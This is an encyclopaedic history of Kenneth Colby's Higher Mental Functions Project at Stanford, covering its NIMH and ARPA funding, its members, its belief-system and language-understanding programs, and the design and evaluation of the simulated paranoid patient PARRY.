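# Kenneth Colby's Higher Mental Functions Project at Stanford

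## The group, its funding and its place in the Stanford AI Laboratory

The Higher Mental Functions Project was a research group at Stanford University that used computers to study how people believe, reason and feel, and how those processes go wrong in mental illness. The psychiatrist Kenneth Mark Colby (1920–2001) led it at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory from 1968 until he left for the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 1974. Its members wrote programs that modelled the beliefs of individual people, programs that interviewed people in typed English, and a program to encourage speech in autistic children who did not talk. Their best-known program is PARRY, which answers an interviewer's typed questions as a paranoid patient might. The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) paid for the research, while the laboratory's main funder was the Advanced Research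 Projects Agency (ARPA) of the US Defense Department.

### Colby's route to computing

Colby graduated from Yale's medical school in 1943 and practised psychoanalysis for the first decades of his career. In 1951, while a clinical associate at the San Francisco Institute of Psychoanalysis, he published *A Primer for Psychotherapists*, a small handbook of elementary principles. He later became disenchanted with psychoanalysis. In the University of California's *In Memoriam Kenneth Mark Colby*, James Spar and Michael McGuire attribute this to the field's reliance on reports of clinical findings. Colby held that these reports mixed "facts, fabulations, and fictives" so thoroughly that no reader could sort them, and that no one could tell how a report related to what had happened in the treatment session. He concluded that they did not qualify as scientific data.

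Colby turned to computers in 1961, during a year's fellowship at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, a research institute at Stanford. He came away convinced that computer models offered a more scientific way to study thought and its disorders. A theory written as a program has to be explicit, and a researcher can run experiments on the program that nobody could try on a patient. A program alone does not solve the problem with clinical reports, because researchers still have to find out what a person believes before they can model it. Interviewing therefore became a large part of the group's work.

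Spar and McGuire write that Colby joined Stanford's Department of Computer Science in the early 1960s, but Earnest (1973), in *The First Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence Research at Stanford*, dates the department's formation to January 1965. Colby was already writing about computer programs by 1964, when a psychiatric journal published his paper "Experimental Treatment of Neurotic Computer Programs". In 1967 NIMH gave him a career award for research scientists. By October 1970, when Forsythe and Miller (1970) surveyed the department's projects in *Research in the Computer Science Department and Selected Other Research in Computing*, he had closed his private practice to work on computer simulation full time.

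### An affiliated project

John McCarthy, a computer scientist who had helped to organise the first artificial intelligence project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, started the laboratory that Colby's group joined. He came to Stanford in 1962 and set it up as the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project. ARPA began funding it on June 15, 1963, when it had six people. In 1966 it outgrew its space on campus and moved to the D. C. Power Laboratory in the foothills above, where it installed its own time-shared computer, which many people could use at once from separate terminals. Its researchers worked on robot arms, computer vision, speech recognition and programs that prove theorems. Earnest, who ran the laboratory's administration, counted just over 100 people in early 1968, about half of them funded by ARPA. Colby and his group arrived that year with separate funding from NIMH.

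The group's research predated the move. In March 1971, McCarthy, Samuel and colleagues wrote in *Project Technical Report* that it had been going on for seven years, or since about 1964. By 1968, Colby had also published with the programmers Lawrence Tesler and Horace Enea, two of his later collaborators.

In June 1969, McCarthy, Samuel and colleagues asked ARPA for $1,975,859 to run the laboratory for eighteen months (*Proposal for Continuation of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project*, 1969). Their chart of the laboratory's structure put Colby under "Models of Cognitive Processes", alongside Jerome Feldman's research on language and Edward Feigenbaum's Heuristic DENDRAL, a program that infers the structure of organic molecules from measurements. All of this work aimed to model thinking in a program. About $302,000 of the request was for Heuristic DENDRAL, but none was for Colby's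 group, which the proposal describes as an affiliated project.

Later documents also treat the group as separate from the laboratory's own projects. The 1971 report, which is largely the text of a new proposal to ARPA, again calls the group affiliated and leaves it out of the funding request. In 1973 Earnest listed it under "Associated Projects", with an Air Force-sponsored holography project, research on computer music, and the processing of pictures of Mars for NASA. The Computer Science Department's chart of October 1970 shows the group as a separate project on the same level as McCarthy's, with Colby as principal investigator. An affiliated project therefore had its own director and sponsor, but shared some of the laboratory's staff and published in its series of memos. The 1970 and 1971 reports call the work "Computer Simulation of Belief Systems", while those of 1969 and 1973 call it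 "Higher Mental Functions".

### Two research problems

One of the two problems set out for the group in the 1969 proposal was credibility, or how a person or program judges new information on the basis of what it already believes. The relevant variables are hard to control in human subjects, because an experimenter cannot list everything a person believes, let alone change one belief while keeping the rest fixed. Colby's solution was to build artificial belief systems, which stored sets of statements along with rules for judging new ones. The experimenter could then control the process under study as fully as possible.

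The other problem was to write programs that ask questions in ordinary English. The group was developing a program that would analyse the meaning of what a person typed and form its next question from the information it had received so far. A simpler program can conduct an interview of sorts from a fixed set of questions without understanding any of the replies.

In the research plan that Forsythe and Miller printed in 1970, modeling a person's beliefs depended on interviewing. The group interviewed the person to collect the beliefs, then went back and asked the same person to confirm or reject what the model produced. Human interviewers bring their own bias to both steps, and the group blamed this bias for much of the unreliability of psychiatric diagnosis. It hoped to replace human interviewers with a program that would conduct every interview the same way, but programs still handled English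 too poorly, so it kept using people for the time being.

The 1970 plan also differs in emphasis from the 1969 proposal. Its long-term goal is better theories of "psychopathological processes" (the mental processes at work in psychiatric illness), and it treats mental disorder and psychotherapy as problems of information processing. Later, it describes benefits to computer science in typed dialogue between people and machines, the organisation of memory, and searching large stores of data. The plan's headings ("Specific Aims", "Methods of Procedure", "Significance of this Research") read like those of a medical grant application, and the text may well have started as one. The same text reappears almost word for word in the 1971 report. Most of the collaborators named in the plan are also clinical, including two psychiatric centres for disturbed children, a veterans' hospital and trainee psychiatrists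 at Stanford.

### Members

The budget in the 1969 proposal names eight people. If those without a stated fraction worked full time, the group filled the equivalent of just under six full-time posts during term, in a laboratory of about a hundred people. The 1971 report lists only researchers, without job titles. It names all six researchers from 1969 and one new one, Malcolm Newey.

| Person | Post in June 1969 | On the March 1971 list | Background and work |
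|---|---|---|---|
| Kenneth Colby | Principal investigator, senior research associate | Yes | Psychiatrist and psychoanalyst; directed the group |
| Franklin Hilf | Research associate | Yes | Held a doctorate; worked on psychiatric interviewing by teletype |
| Roger Schank | Programmer | Yes | Linguist; worked on representing the meaning of sentences |
| Lawrence Tesler | Programmer | Yes | Worked on the storage of beliefs and the analysis of English |
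| David Canfield Smith | Research programmer, four-fifths time | Yes | Worked on programming languages, belief dialogues and the program for autistic children |
| Sylvia Weber | Student research assistant, half time in term and full time in summer | Yes | Worked on the analysis of English and on PARRY |
| Malcolm Newey | Not listed | Yes | Role unclear |
| Kenneth Down | Research coordinator, one-tenth time | No (support staff) | Administration |
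| Q. Baur | Secretary, half time | No (support staff) | Administration |

Newey's role is hard to establish. His name does not appear on any of the 23 publications that McCarthy and colleagues listed for the group in 1971, or in the bibliography that Earnest compiled for it in 1973.

The sources disagree about Schank's post. The budget in the 1969 proposal by McCarthy and colleagues lists him as a programmer, but the staff list near the front of the same proposal lists him as "Dr. Roger Schank". The title was correct, since he had completed a doctorate in linguistics at the University of Texas that March. According to Encyclopedia.com's biographical entry *Schank, Roger C(arl)*, he was a research associate in computer science at Stanford in 1968–69 and an assistant professor of linguistics and computer science from 1969 to 1974. The department's chart of October 1970 lists him among the faculty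 and research associates, which fits the later part of that account. "Programmer" was most likely a payroll title left over from before his doctorate, and it describes his work poorly. His thesis set out conceptual dependency, a way of representing the meaning of a sentence independently of its wording, and the group's programs for understanding English drew on it.

Horace Enea is on neither staff list, but Forsythe and Miller named him in October 1970 as one of the project's faculty and research associates, together with Schank and Hilf. He was also one of Colby's most regular co-authors. He and Colby published on computer understanding of typed dialogue in 1967, and in 1968 Enea wrote a report on MLISP, the programming language that the group used for its belief models. Co-authorship alone is weak evidence of membership, since William Hall and William Wittner each co-wrote one of the group's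 interviewing papers of March 1970 and are also on neither list.

Earnest's bibliography lists nothing by Enea between August 1969 and May 1973, then four papers from the middle of 1973, written with Colby, Smith or Tesler. Most likely, Enea worked with Colby from 1967, was not on the group's payroll in June 1969, held a post in the autumn of 1970, had given it up by March 1971, and was collaborating again by 1973. He may have worked with the group throughout, since a researcher whose salary came from elsewhere could easily have dropped off a staff list while continuing the work.

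### Who paid

The laboratory's technical reports of April 1970 and March 1971 carry the same notice at the front, which lists ARPA (contract SD-183) and NIMH (grant PHS MH 066-45-08) as each providing part of the support. These reports cover the whole laboratory, including its work on robot arms, and the notice names every agency that had paid for any of it. The notice therefore does not establish that both agencies paid for Colby's research.

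One passage in the April 1970 report, which Forsythe and Miller reprinted, makes the source of funding less clear. The staff wrote that ARPA had supported the work except where they noted otherwise, and in describing Colby's project they mentioned NIMH only in connection with computer-mediated interviewing, in which interviewer and patient communicate by typing. Taken literally, this would mean that ARPA paid for the models of belief.

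The budgets suggest the opposite, and they are better evidence because they were written to tell ARPA exactly what it would be paying for. The 1969 budget includes no money for the Higher Mental Functions Project because the project had separate support. It lists Colby's staff under "Associated Groups - Non-Direct Support" without salaries, so it doesn't show the size of the NIMH grant. In 1971 McCarthy and colleagues again left the group out of their request and stated that NIMH would support it under grant MH06645-10. Together the two proposals cover January 1970 to June 1973.

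The two grant numbers refer to one grant. In US health agencies' numbering, the last two digits give the year of support, so these numbers are for its eighth and tenth years. If the tenth year began around July 1971, when the new proposal was due to take effect, the first would have begun around 1962, soon after Colby's fellowship year. This was presumably the group's research grant. NIMH paid for Colby's career award separately.

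ARPA's money reached some of the people who worked with Colby, but it paid for the laboratory's own work and does not amount to ARPA funding for his research. Smith spent four-fifths of his time with Colby and the rest as a systems programmer for the laboratory. In its 1969 proposal, the laboratory asked ARPA for $1,080 for Smith's programming over the first six months and $2,290 over the following year. Down gave nine-tenths of his time to the laboratory, and Baur worked equally for Colby and the laboratory. The 1971 proposal names Schank, who also worked with Colby, as one of two linguists who would lead a small new project on machine translation, for which the laboratory wanted ARPA's support.

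The larger benefit was probably the equipment. ARPA spent $9.2 million on the laboratory in its first ten years, of which $2.4 million, about 26 per cent, went on buying or renting computers and related hardware. Earnest wrote that the laboratory and its associated projects had shared some purchases and rentals of computer equipment on a quid pro quo basis, but he did not say what each project contributed. Under this arrangement NIMH paid for Colby's research and probably for some of the shared machinery, while ARPA supported the group indirectly, through a computing installation far larger than a team of six could have justified for itself.

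## Models of belief and programs for understanding English

Colby and John Gilbert described his first published model of a mind, a neurotic one, in the 1964 paper "Programming a computer model of neurosis". *Kenneth Colby*, his profile at CASBS, where he had spent a fellowship year, lists the paper among his articles. The program stored a patient's beliefs as short sentences, each with a number for its emotional charge. It took a highly charged belief, such as "I hate father", and searched for others that conflicted with it, such as "I must love father". When it found a conflict, it replaced the belief with an altered version compatible with the rest of the system.

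The alterations were simple versions of the defence mechanisms in psychoanalytic theory. In projection, for example, the program swaps subject and object, so "I hate father" becomes "father hates me". The altered belief gives the emotion a partial outlet, but the original stays in the store and can cause the same conflict again. Because Colby supplied both the beliefs and the rules for distorting them, the program's neurotic output is weak evidence that patients' minds work this way.

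In *Computer simulation of change in personal belief systems*, Colby (1967) distinguished models from theories but held that a program could serve as a model of a human belief system. By then his interest was moving from neurotic conflict to the more general question of how people decide what to believe.

### Storing and searching beliefs

A model of belief needs a way to find the stored beliefs that are relevant to a new statement. Tesler, Enea and Colby (1968), in *A Directed Graph Representation for Computer Simulation of Belief Systems*, used a directed graph, which is a set of points (nodes) with one-way links between them. The direction matters because "Tom trusts Ann" and "Ann trusts Tom" are different beliefs. In a simple graph of this kind, Ann has a single node, and every belief about her connects to it. A program given a new statement about Ann can start at her node and follow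 the links to its other beliefs about her, without searching every stored belief.

Cordell Green and Bertram Raphael's 1968 question-answering program treated a question as a theorem and tried to prove the answer from stored facts. This method suits consistent facts, but people often hold contradictory beliefs, and in standard logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction. A model of a person has to tolerate inconsistency and still treat some statements as more believable than others.

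In May 1969 Colby, Tesler and Enea presented the work at the first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, in Washington, in a paper called "Experiments with a Search Algorithm for the Data Base of a Human Belief System". The conference proceedings list it under "Psychological Modeling", directly after a paper by Robert Abelson and Carol Reich on extracting meaning from sentences.

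Searching was a psychological problem as well as an engineering one, because the choice of algorithm affects what the model ends up believing, even if its stored beliefs match the person's exactly. Suppose that a store holds one belief that supports a new statement and another that contradicts it. A search that stops after finding the supporting belief will make the statement look too credible, but a search that always covers every belief becomes slow as the store grows.

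*Dialogues Between Humans and an Artificial Belief System* (Colby and Smith, 1969), presented at the same conference, describes a program that could acquire beliefs by talking to people. The program accepted information, answered questions, and worked out the credibility of each piece of information and of the person who supplied it. Colby and Smith first gave it highly credible beliefs from a source that it trusted highly, then had it talk with other people.

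Rating informants as well as statements makes the model more realistic, since people judge a claim partly by who makes it. It also gives the first source a lasting advantage. If the program lowers its rating of anyone who contradicts its starting beliefs, it will give less weight to everything else that person tells it, including things that are true. This may be a fair model of a stubborn person, but it makes the result depend heavily on the order in which the program meets its informants. Colby and Smith described the dialogues as still under way. They showed that the program could hold such conversations, but not whether its judgments resembled a person's.

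The group later defined belief more exactly. In their paper on PARRY, Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971) described it as an attitude of acceptance, rejection or uncertainty towards the truth of a "conceptual representation" of some situation. On this definition, a person's belief is about the situation a sentence describes, however it is worded, so a program that learns from typed English needs a way to get from the words to the situation.

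### From words to concepts

Colby and Enea described the group's first attempt at this, a program, in their 1967 paper "Heuristic Methods for Computer Understanding of Natural Language in Context-Restricted On-Line Dialogues". Heuristic methods are rules of thumb that usually work, and they are more likely to work when the context is restricted. For instance, a program that takes part only in psychiatric interviews can ignore the economic meaning of "depression". But its rules may fail when the conversation moves to another subject.

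Schank's approach was more ambitious. In his thesis, which the laboratory issued as a memo in March 1969, he argued that a conceptual structure underlies language and that a machine should store what it learns in that form. Conceptual dependency represents a sentence as a set of concepts and the relations between them. Each language has its own rules for turning these structures into sentences, and a program can run the rules in reverse to find the concepts in a sentence.

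The reversed rules often produce more than one reading, so Schank added a store of knowledge about the world to eliminate the impossible ones. Each concept has a "semantic file" that lists its defining characteristics and the relations it can have with other concepts. Much of the file comes from a hierarchy of categories. Once "girl" is classified under "human being", for example, the program can fill in the file for "girl" with information about human beings in general.

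The sentence "The man gave the girl a book" illustrates the procedure:

1. The program looks up the words and finds three things (a man, a girl and a book) and an action, giving.
2. The rules for English word order make the man the giver. Two nouns follow the verb, however, which leaves two possible readings: he gave the book to the girl, or he gave the girl to the book.
3. The program checks both readings against the semantic files. A recipient has to be able to possess things. Human beings can, but books cannot, so it rejects the second reading.
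4. It stores a structure in which the man is the actor, the book is the object and the girl is the recipient.

"The man gave the girl a book" and "The girl received a book from the man" describe the same event, and a representation of meaning should make that clear. Otherwise, a model of belief would have to treat the two sentences as separate claims.

Schank reported that the parser (the part that analyses sentences) was "operable" and that the system had generated coherent sentences. It is unclear from the word "operable" how much English the parser could handle. He and Tesler described the parser at the Washington conference in "A Conceptual Parser for Natural Language". The online computer science bibliography dblp lists the paper in the same proceedings as the belief experiments.

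Schank's views also put him at odds with Noam Chomsky, the most influential linguist of the period, whose theory started from the grammatical structure of sentences. In an April 1969 memo, Schank criticised Chomsky's notion of "competence", a speaker's idealised knowledge of a language as distinct from their use of it. Schank wanted a linguistic theory based on concepts.

Researchers within the laboratory also disagreed about how to represent the content of a sentence. McCarthy and colleagues described two views in their 1971 plan for machine translation. The linguists, Schank and Yorick Wilks, were "betting on" a non-logical form such as a network. McCarthy expected that the meaning of English would have to be worked out along the lines of mathematical logic, with precise rules for what each phrase refers to. The group planned to explore both approaches, probably by building two translators.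 Both sides agreed that conventional grammatical analysis was not fundamental and that a translator needed some representation of meaning between the two languages. Schank was also studying how a network of memories might help to establish what a speaker means, as opposed to what the sentence means.

### The 1970 parser and the turn to patterns

In *Spinoza II* (1970), Schank, Tesler and Sylvia Weber, who later published as Sylvia Weber Russell, stopped relying on grammar rules for parsing and used rules about concepts instead. They also introduced a system of conceptual cases, which are the roles that go with an action, and classified actions (ACTs, in Schank's terminology) partly by the cases each one permits.

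In the example above, the 1969 procedure uses word order to propose readings and then uses meaning to reject the bad ones. With conceptual cases, meaning can guide the analysis from the start. Once the program has recognised an act of giving, it can look for words that fit the roles of giver, object and recipient. Unusual word order should then cause less trouble. However, someone has to describe every action and category in advance, and a word missing from the dictionary may leave the program without the action it needs to organise the rest of the sentence.

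PARRY used a simpler method, pattern matching. A pattern is a sequence of words or word classes, some of them variable, that the program compares with the interviewer's input. A pattern for "someone gave someone something" would fit the example sentence without any knowledge of what giving involves. It would not fit "The girl received a book from the man", so the programmer would have to write a second pattern and link it to the same meaning. Schank's method is supposed to find what such sentences have in common, whereas a pattern matcher only works if its author anticipated each wording.

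Colby preferred patterns for practical reasons. In a 1974 paper with Roger Parkison and William Faught, he argued that parsers that analyse a sentence word by word are too fragile for live interviews in unrestricted English. Interviewers use idioms, leave words out, make typing errors and expect a reply within seconds. A pattern matcher can skip words it does not recognise and still match enough of the message to answer. This is a good argument for using patterns in an interview program, which must always give a plausible reply, but it has less force for a program that stores what it is told as a belief, because skipping a word such as "not" can reverse the meaning.

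Meanwhile, Schank continued his work on meaning-based analysis. By the spring of 1973 he and Charles Rieger had a working program that drew inferences from conceptual structures, both while it analysed a sentence and afterwards.

### Programming languages

The group wrote its belief models in a version of LISP, the language that McCarthy had designed for handling lists of symbols. LISP programs are full of nested parentheses, which are easy for a computer to process but tiring for people to read. Enea's MLISP let programmers use a more familiar notation. In an example from HOPL, an online encyclopaedia of programming languages, `if a=b then c else d` in MLISP becomes `(cond ((= a b) c) (t d))` in LISP.

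Enea wrote the first version of MLISP for an IBM 360/67. Smith then moved it to the laboratory's own machines and added features such as a new kind of loop. Smith's *MLISP Users' Manual* (1969) calls it a "pre-processor", meaning it translates a program into LISP before LISP runs it. His *MLISP* (1970) presents it as a high-level language in its own right, intended to make LISP programs easier to write and understand and to remedy some of LISP's shortcomings.

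Members of the group were using MLISP2 by 1971. Smith and Enea (1973), in *MLISP2*, list three additions to MLISP's notation: programmers could extend the language or define new ones, match input against patterns, and use backtracking. The report's cover names NIMH, a mental health agency, as the sponsor.

A program that uses backtracking saves its current state before making a guess, carries on as if the guess were right, and returns to the saved state if it runs into a contradiction. This is useful for analysing English, where the right reading of a word may depend on what comes later. In "The old man the boats", a reader who takes "old man" as a noun phrase reaches the end without finding a verb, and has to go back and read "man" as the verb. A program could instead follow every reading at once, but this uses more memory. Tesler, Enea and Smith (1973) pointed out in *LISP70* that a backtracking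 program may never detect a wrong guess if that guess leads into an endless computation.

LISP70 was the planned successor to MLISP2. Its compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, consisted mainly of tables of rewrite rules. Each rule paired an input pattern with an output pattern, and programmers could add their own rules. Tesler and colleagues illustrated this with a small table, SQUARE, which at first had rules only for squaring 1, 2 and 5. They then added a rule for 17 and a general rule that passed two copies of any number to another table, TIMES.

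| Input to SQUARE | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The original rule for 2 applies | 4 |
| 17 | The added rule for 17 applies | 289 |
| 6 | The general rule passes 6 and 6 to TIMES, which has a rule for that pair | 36 |
| 3 | The general rule passes 3 and 3 to TIMES, which has no rule that fits | None |

The general rule also fits 2 and 17, but LISP70 normally tries specific rules before general ones. A programmer could therefore add an exception without working out where in the table it belonged.

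The same mechanism could store beliefs. Tesler and colleagues showed several ways to write "Socrates is a man" as a rule, one of which pairs the statement with the output "CREDIBILITY IS 80". A program could then retrieve every stored assertion that fitted a pattern, or only the first. A belief model has to choose between these two kinds of search, and LISP70 would have offered both as part of the language.

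The designers of LISP70 also wanted it to run on different computers. The compiler translated MLISP into LISP, then into a language for an imaginary "ideal machine", and then into instructions for a real one. To move LISP70 to another computer, a programmer would replace the tables for the last stages and supply some basic input and output routines. In a second draft from the same month, Tesler, Enea and Smith (1973) distinguished "tailoring" a language by adding facilities for a particular kind of problem from "tuning" it so that frequently used statements run faster.

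The same freedom in MLISP2 had made programs shorter and easier to read, but each programmer tended to develop a personal notation that confused everyone else. The core of LISP70 ran on the laboratory's PDP-10 computer, but a status note for 1 February 1973 describes it as "very buggy" and unavailable to users. The expanded version for natural language and the simulation of thought was still under development.

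### *Computer Models of Thought and Language*

In 1973 Schank and Colby edited *Computer Models of Thought and Language*, a book of chapters by themselves and other researchers in the field. Schank wrote about identifying the concepts that underlie sentences, Colby about simulating belief systems, Abelson about the structure of belief systems, and Wilks about machine translation. Terry Winograd described his program for conversing with a simulated robot about coloured blocks on a table, a world small enough for the program to hold a complete description of it.

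## PARRY, the simulated paranoid patient, and how it was tested

An interviewer may ask a psychiatric patient about almost anything, so PARRY could not rely on a small, fully described world like Winograd's. The group narrowed the problem by simulating a patient who kept returning to one subject. *Artificial Paranoia* (Colby, Weber and Hilf, 1971) used "paranoid" for a way of thinking dominated by false beliefs that other people intend harm. In earlier studies, psychiatrists had agreed 80 to 95 per cent of the time on whether a patient was paranoid, though much less on the subtypes. Expert judges therefore had a fairly consistent standard for judging a simulation.

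The simulated patient is a single man of 28 who works as a post office clerk. He likes films and horse racing, and he is touchy about his looks, family, religion, education and sex life. A few months ago he attacked a bookmaker over an unpaid bet, and he now believes the bookmaker's friends in the underworld will have him hurt or killed. He is eager to tell this story, but only to a listener who seems safe.

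### One question through the 1971 program

Suppose that the interviewer types "Do you think you might be paranoid?" The example comes from *The Processes of the Model* (1973), a draft chapter in Colby's computer files that describes the first version of PARRY. The program handles the question in four steps:

1. It splits the input into a list of words and classifies it as a question or a statement. Requests such as "tell me about yourself" count as questions.
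2. It runs five scans in a fixed order. They look for a suggestion that the patient is mentally ill, a reference to the Mafia, a sensitive subject, a "flare" (a subject that leads towards the Mafia, such as bookmakers or gangsters), and a remark about the relationship between interviewer and patient. The first scan catches this question because it contains "you" and a word from a list of terms for abnormality.
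3. It raises the patient's levels of anger, fear and mistrust.
4. It takes the next reply from a list written for this situation, such as "I think I know what you doctors are up to", and deletes it from the list so that it cannot appear twice. If the list is empty, the program asks to change the subject, and if it has also run out of ways to ask that, it ends the interview.

The three emotional levels run from 0 to 20. Insults raise anger and physical threats raise fear, both by the same rule:

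new level = old level + rise × (20 − old level)

The rise is a fraction that depends on the input. In the 1973 draft it is 0.3 for a question implying mental illness and 0.5 for a direct statement such as "You are delusional". Anger can start at 0 or 10, which gives these results:

| Anger before | After the question | After the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 13 | 15 |

An insult therefore raises anger less when the patient is already angry. The rule in the 1971 paper is more likely to be correct than the one in the draft, which applies the fractions to the current level instead of the distance from 20. Under the draft's rule, no insult could raise anger from 0.

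Mistrust goes up whenever anger or fear does:

new mistrust = old mistrust + 0.5 × rise × (20 − old mistrust)

As printed, this formula has the name of the emotion where "rise" stands here. Taken literally, that would send mistrust far above 20 after one insult, so the authors almost certainly meant the fraction. With a rise of 0.3, mistrust goes from 0 to 3. (In the 1971 paper a suggestion of mental illness also raises fear, which would push mistrust higher still.)

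After each exchange, anger falls by 1, fear by 0.3 and mistrust by 0.05. Anger of 6 therefore disappears after six calm exchanges. Mistrust also has a floor below which it cannot fall, and every insult raises that floor by a fifth of the increase the formula above would give from the floor's current level. In the example, the floor rises from 0 to 0.6, and mistrust would take 48 calm exchanges to fall to it. One tactless question can therefore affect the rest of an interview. Colby and colleagues described the numbers as somewhat arbitrary settings for this one patient and did not make them part of their theory.

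The levels affect how the program interprets later input as well as how it replies. It takes an ambiguous word such as "bug" (an insect or a wiretap) as a reference to the Mafia only if mistrust is above a threshold. A compliment calms a trusting patient but angers a mistrustful one. In *The Central Processes of the Model* (1974), a revision of the draft chapter, "I understand you" normally gets a friendly answer, but a hostile one when anger and fear are high.

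If none of the scans finds anything, the program checks fear and then anger. If fear is high, it questions the interviewer's motives or, in extreme cases, ends the conversation. If anger is high, it makes a hostile remark. Otherwise it tries to answer the question, and if it cannot, it may move on to the next line of its story. In one demonstration the interviewer asked whether the bookmaker had got even. The program could not analyse the question and replied that no one has any power over gangsters, as an evasive patient might. Colby, Weber and Hilf acknowledged that a one-track mind suited a program that worked from keywords. This single-mindedness also makes PARRY hard to evaluate, because a judge may mistake a failure to understand English for a symptom.

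The program came in two versions, strong and weak. The strong version had the delusions about the Mafia, and its emotions rose faster. The weak version showed only hints of suspicion.

### Paranoia as an escape from humiliation

The 1971 program starts with the delusions in place. In *A Symbol-Processing Theory of the Paranoid Mode*, Colby (1973) proposed how a mind might arrive at them. For example, when a man loses his job, a process resembling a conscience judges that something about him is wrong and looks for someone to blame. He first rehearses blaming himself, but this sets off a signal of shame, a warning that accepting the blame would end in humiliation. He then rehearses blaming other people. This brings no warning, so he goes through with it and comes to believe that they have wronged him. From then on, he gives priority to watching for hostile intentions, and he attacks or withdraws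 when he thinks he has found them.

The escape works badly because his behaviour draws criticism and exposes him to the humiliation he was trying to avoid. Blaming others resembles the projection in Colby's 1964 neurosis program, but the later theory ties it to one emotion. Colby also included in his theory an older explanation that traced paranoia to conflict over homosexuality. He argued that a man in a community that condemns homosexuality may condemn himself for it or expect others to accuse him, and either would make him suspicious.

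Colby had better evidence for the later steps than for the earlier ones. Patients told clinicians that they watched for signs of ill will, and experimenters had found that paranoid schizophrenics scanned their surroundings more widely than other schizophrenics. He considered self-blame and its avoidance to be on "shakier ground". One study had found that a recording of a mother criticising her son disrupted paranoid patients' work on a mental task. That suggests sensitivity to criticism but does not show that the patients had first blamed themselves. In this theory, Colby also did not try to explain why a person's conscience condemns some things and not others, or how the whole process develops.

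### Later versions and interviews over the network

The first version of PARRY always answered "Hello" with "Hi". Colby's *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (1974) described a newer version, which he built with Roger Parkison and William Faught, whose reply could vary with the program's beliefs, emotions and intentions. One part used pattern matching to recognise what the interviewer meant, and another selected the response. During the interview, the program also formed a model of the interviewer, including how competent and helpful he seemed.

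Faught, Colby and Parkison (1974), in *The Interaction of Inferences, Affects, and Intentions in a Model of Paranoia*, divided responding into four tasks: inferring facts about the input and the situation, attending to the system's own needs and interests, choosing intentions that serve them, and carrying out actions. They described these as normal processes, then explained how paranoia modifies them. This made the theory easier to examine because readers could see what the group thought paranoia changed. The replies were still prewritten, which Colby considered one of the model's main shortcomings.

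People outside Stanford could interview PARRY over the ARPA network, which linked computers at research centres. By September 1974 its various versions had been interviewed thousands of times. In September 1972 DOCTOR, a version of ELIZA that imitated a psychotherapist, interviewed PARRY, and Vint Cerf published the transcript in 1973. The conversation was entertaining but a poor test, since neither program could judge the other. Shrager (2026), in *PARRY Parries Again*, explains that this DOCTOR descended from a Lisp program by Bernie Cosell and was not Weizenbaum's original. In April 2026 Lars Brinkhoff got PARRY running again from a 1974 copy of the laboratory's system, and Rupert Lane restaged the conversation with the original ELIZA, copying each reply across by hand.

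A programmer who has re-implemented the second version, PARRY2, wrote in *PARRY parries again*, a forum discussion of the revival, that both PARRY2 and the original were at Stanford in 1974. The group developed a third version, PARRY3, on a different computer, SUMEX.

### Rating paranoia

By early 1971, 25 psychiatrists had interviewed PARRY informally. Of these, 23 considered it paranoid and two thought it was brain-damaged, because its replies often missed the point. The group then designed a formal test with advice from Robert Abelson and statistical work by Helena Kraemer, a biostatistician in Stanford's psychiatry department. *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) reported the results.

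Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a man in hospital with a diagnosis of paranoia. Four real patients took part, one of them four times. The interviews used typed messages relayed by a computer, a method called machine-mediated interviewing. The psychiatrists knew about the relay but not that the group had built a simulated patient, although some became suspicious. After each reply, they rated both that reply and the patient as a whole for paranoia, from 0 to 9.

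Weber checked messages before they reached PARRY and retyped any with spelling mistakes or characters the program could not accept. She did not alter its replies. The real patients had no such monitor. The group did not think this difference mattered, but the monitoring protected PARRY from typing errors that might have exposed it as a program.

The group also sent transcripts to 105 psychiatrists chosen at random from the American Psychiatric Association's directory, and 33 returned usable ratings. Each psychiatrist received one interview with PARRY, one with a paranoid patient and one with a patient who was not paranoid. Almost all the ratings for the non-paranoid patients were zero, so typed interviews did not make everyone look paranoid.

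Of the 41 judges in both groups, 15 rated PARRY as more paranoid than the real patient, 20 rated the patient higher and 6 rated them equal. Colby and colleagues took this as evidence of a successful simulation. But the fairly even split hides a large difference between the two versions:

| Version | PARRY more paranoid | Equal | Patient more paranoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Weak | 4 | 2 | 18 |

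The strong version of PARRY seemed more paranoid than the patients and the weak version less so, so combining them made the program look closer to the patients than either version was. The ratings do show that changing the program's settings made it seem more or less paranoid, as intended.

### Telling person from machine

In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...*, Colby and Hilf (1972) were the first to ask judges to identify the computer. They sent pairs of the earlier transcripts to 100 psychiatrists and 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery, this time telling them that one of the two patients was a computer model. Of the 41 psychiatrists who replied, 21 identified it correctly, as did 32 of the 67 computer scientists. Both results are close to chance, but the samples were small, and the psychiatrists'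 result is compatible with a true success rate of about 36 to 67 per cent.

These results are the main basis for the common claim that PARRY passed the Turing test. In the usual version of that test, a judge questions a person and a machine by text and tries to tell which is which. PARRY's judges only read interviews by psychiatrists who did not know that a program was involved and had no reason to try to expose it. Some accounts also wrongly attribute the computer scientists' 48 per cent success rate to the 33 psychiatrists of 1971, who had only rated paranoia.

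Colby and Hilf conceded in 1972 that their model would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing interviewed it themselves. Two years later Colby wrote that telling person from machine was "not a stringent test". He argued that judges accept almost anything as human because nobody had worked out what distinguishes human behaviour over a teletype. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that large language models had passed much harder versions of the test, with live questioning, and the models of 2026 are more capable.

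The group's own follow-up supported Colby's low opinion of the test. Colby and Hilf (1973), in *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, built a version of PARRY that picked its replies at random, whatever the interviewer typed. They sent its interviews, paired with interviews of real patients, to 200 psychiatrists. Judges did no better at identifying this program than at identifying PARRY:

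| Judges | Program | Asked | Replied | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | PARRY | 100 | 41 | 21 (51%) |
| Computer scientists | PARRY | 100 | 67 | 32 (48%) |
| Psychiatrists | Random replies | 200 | 69 | 34 (49%) |

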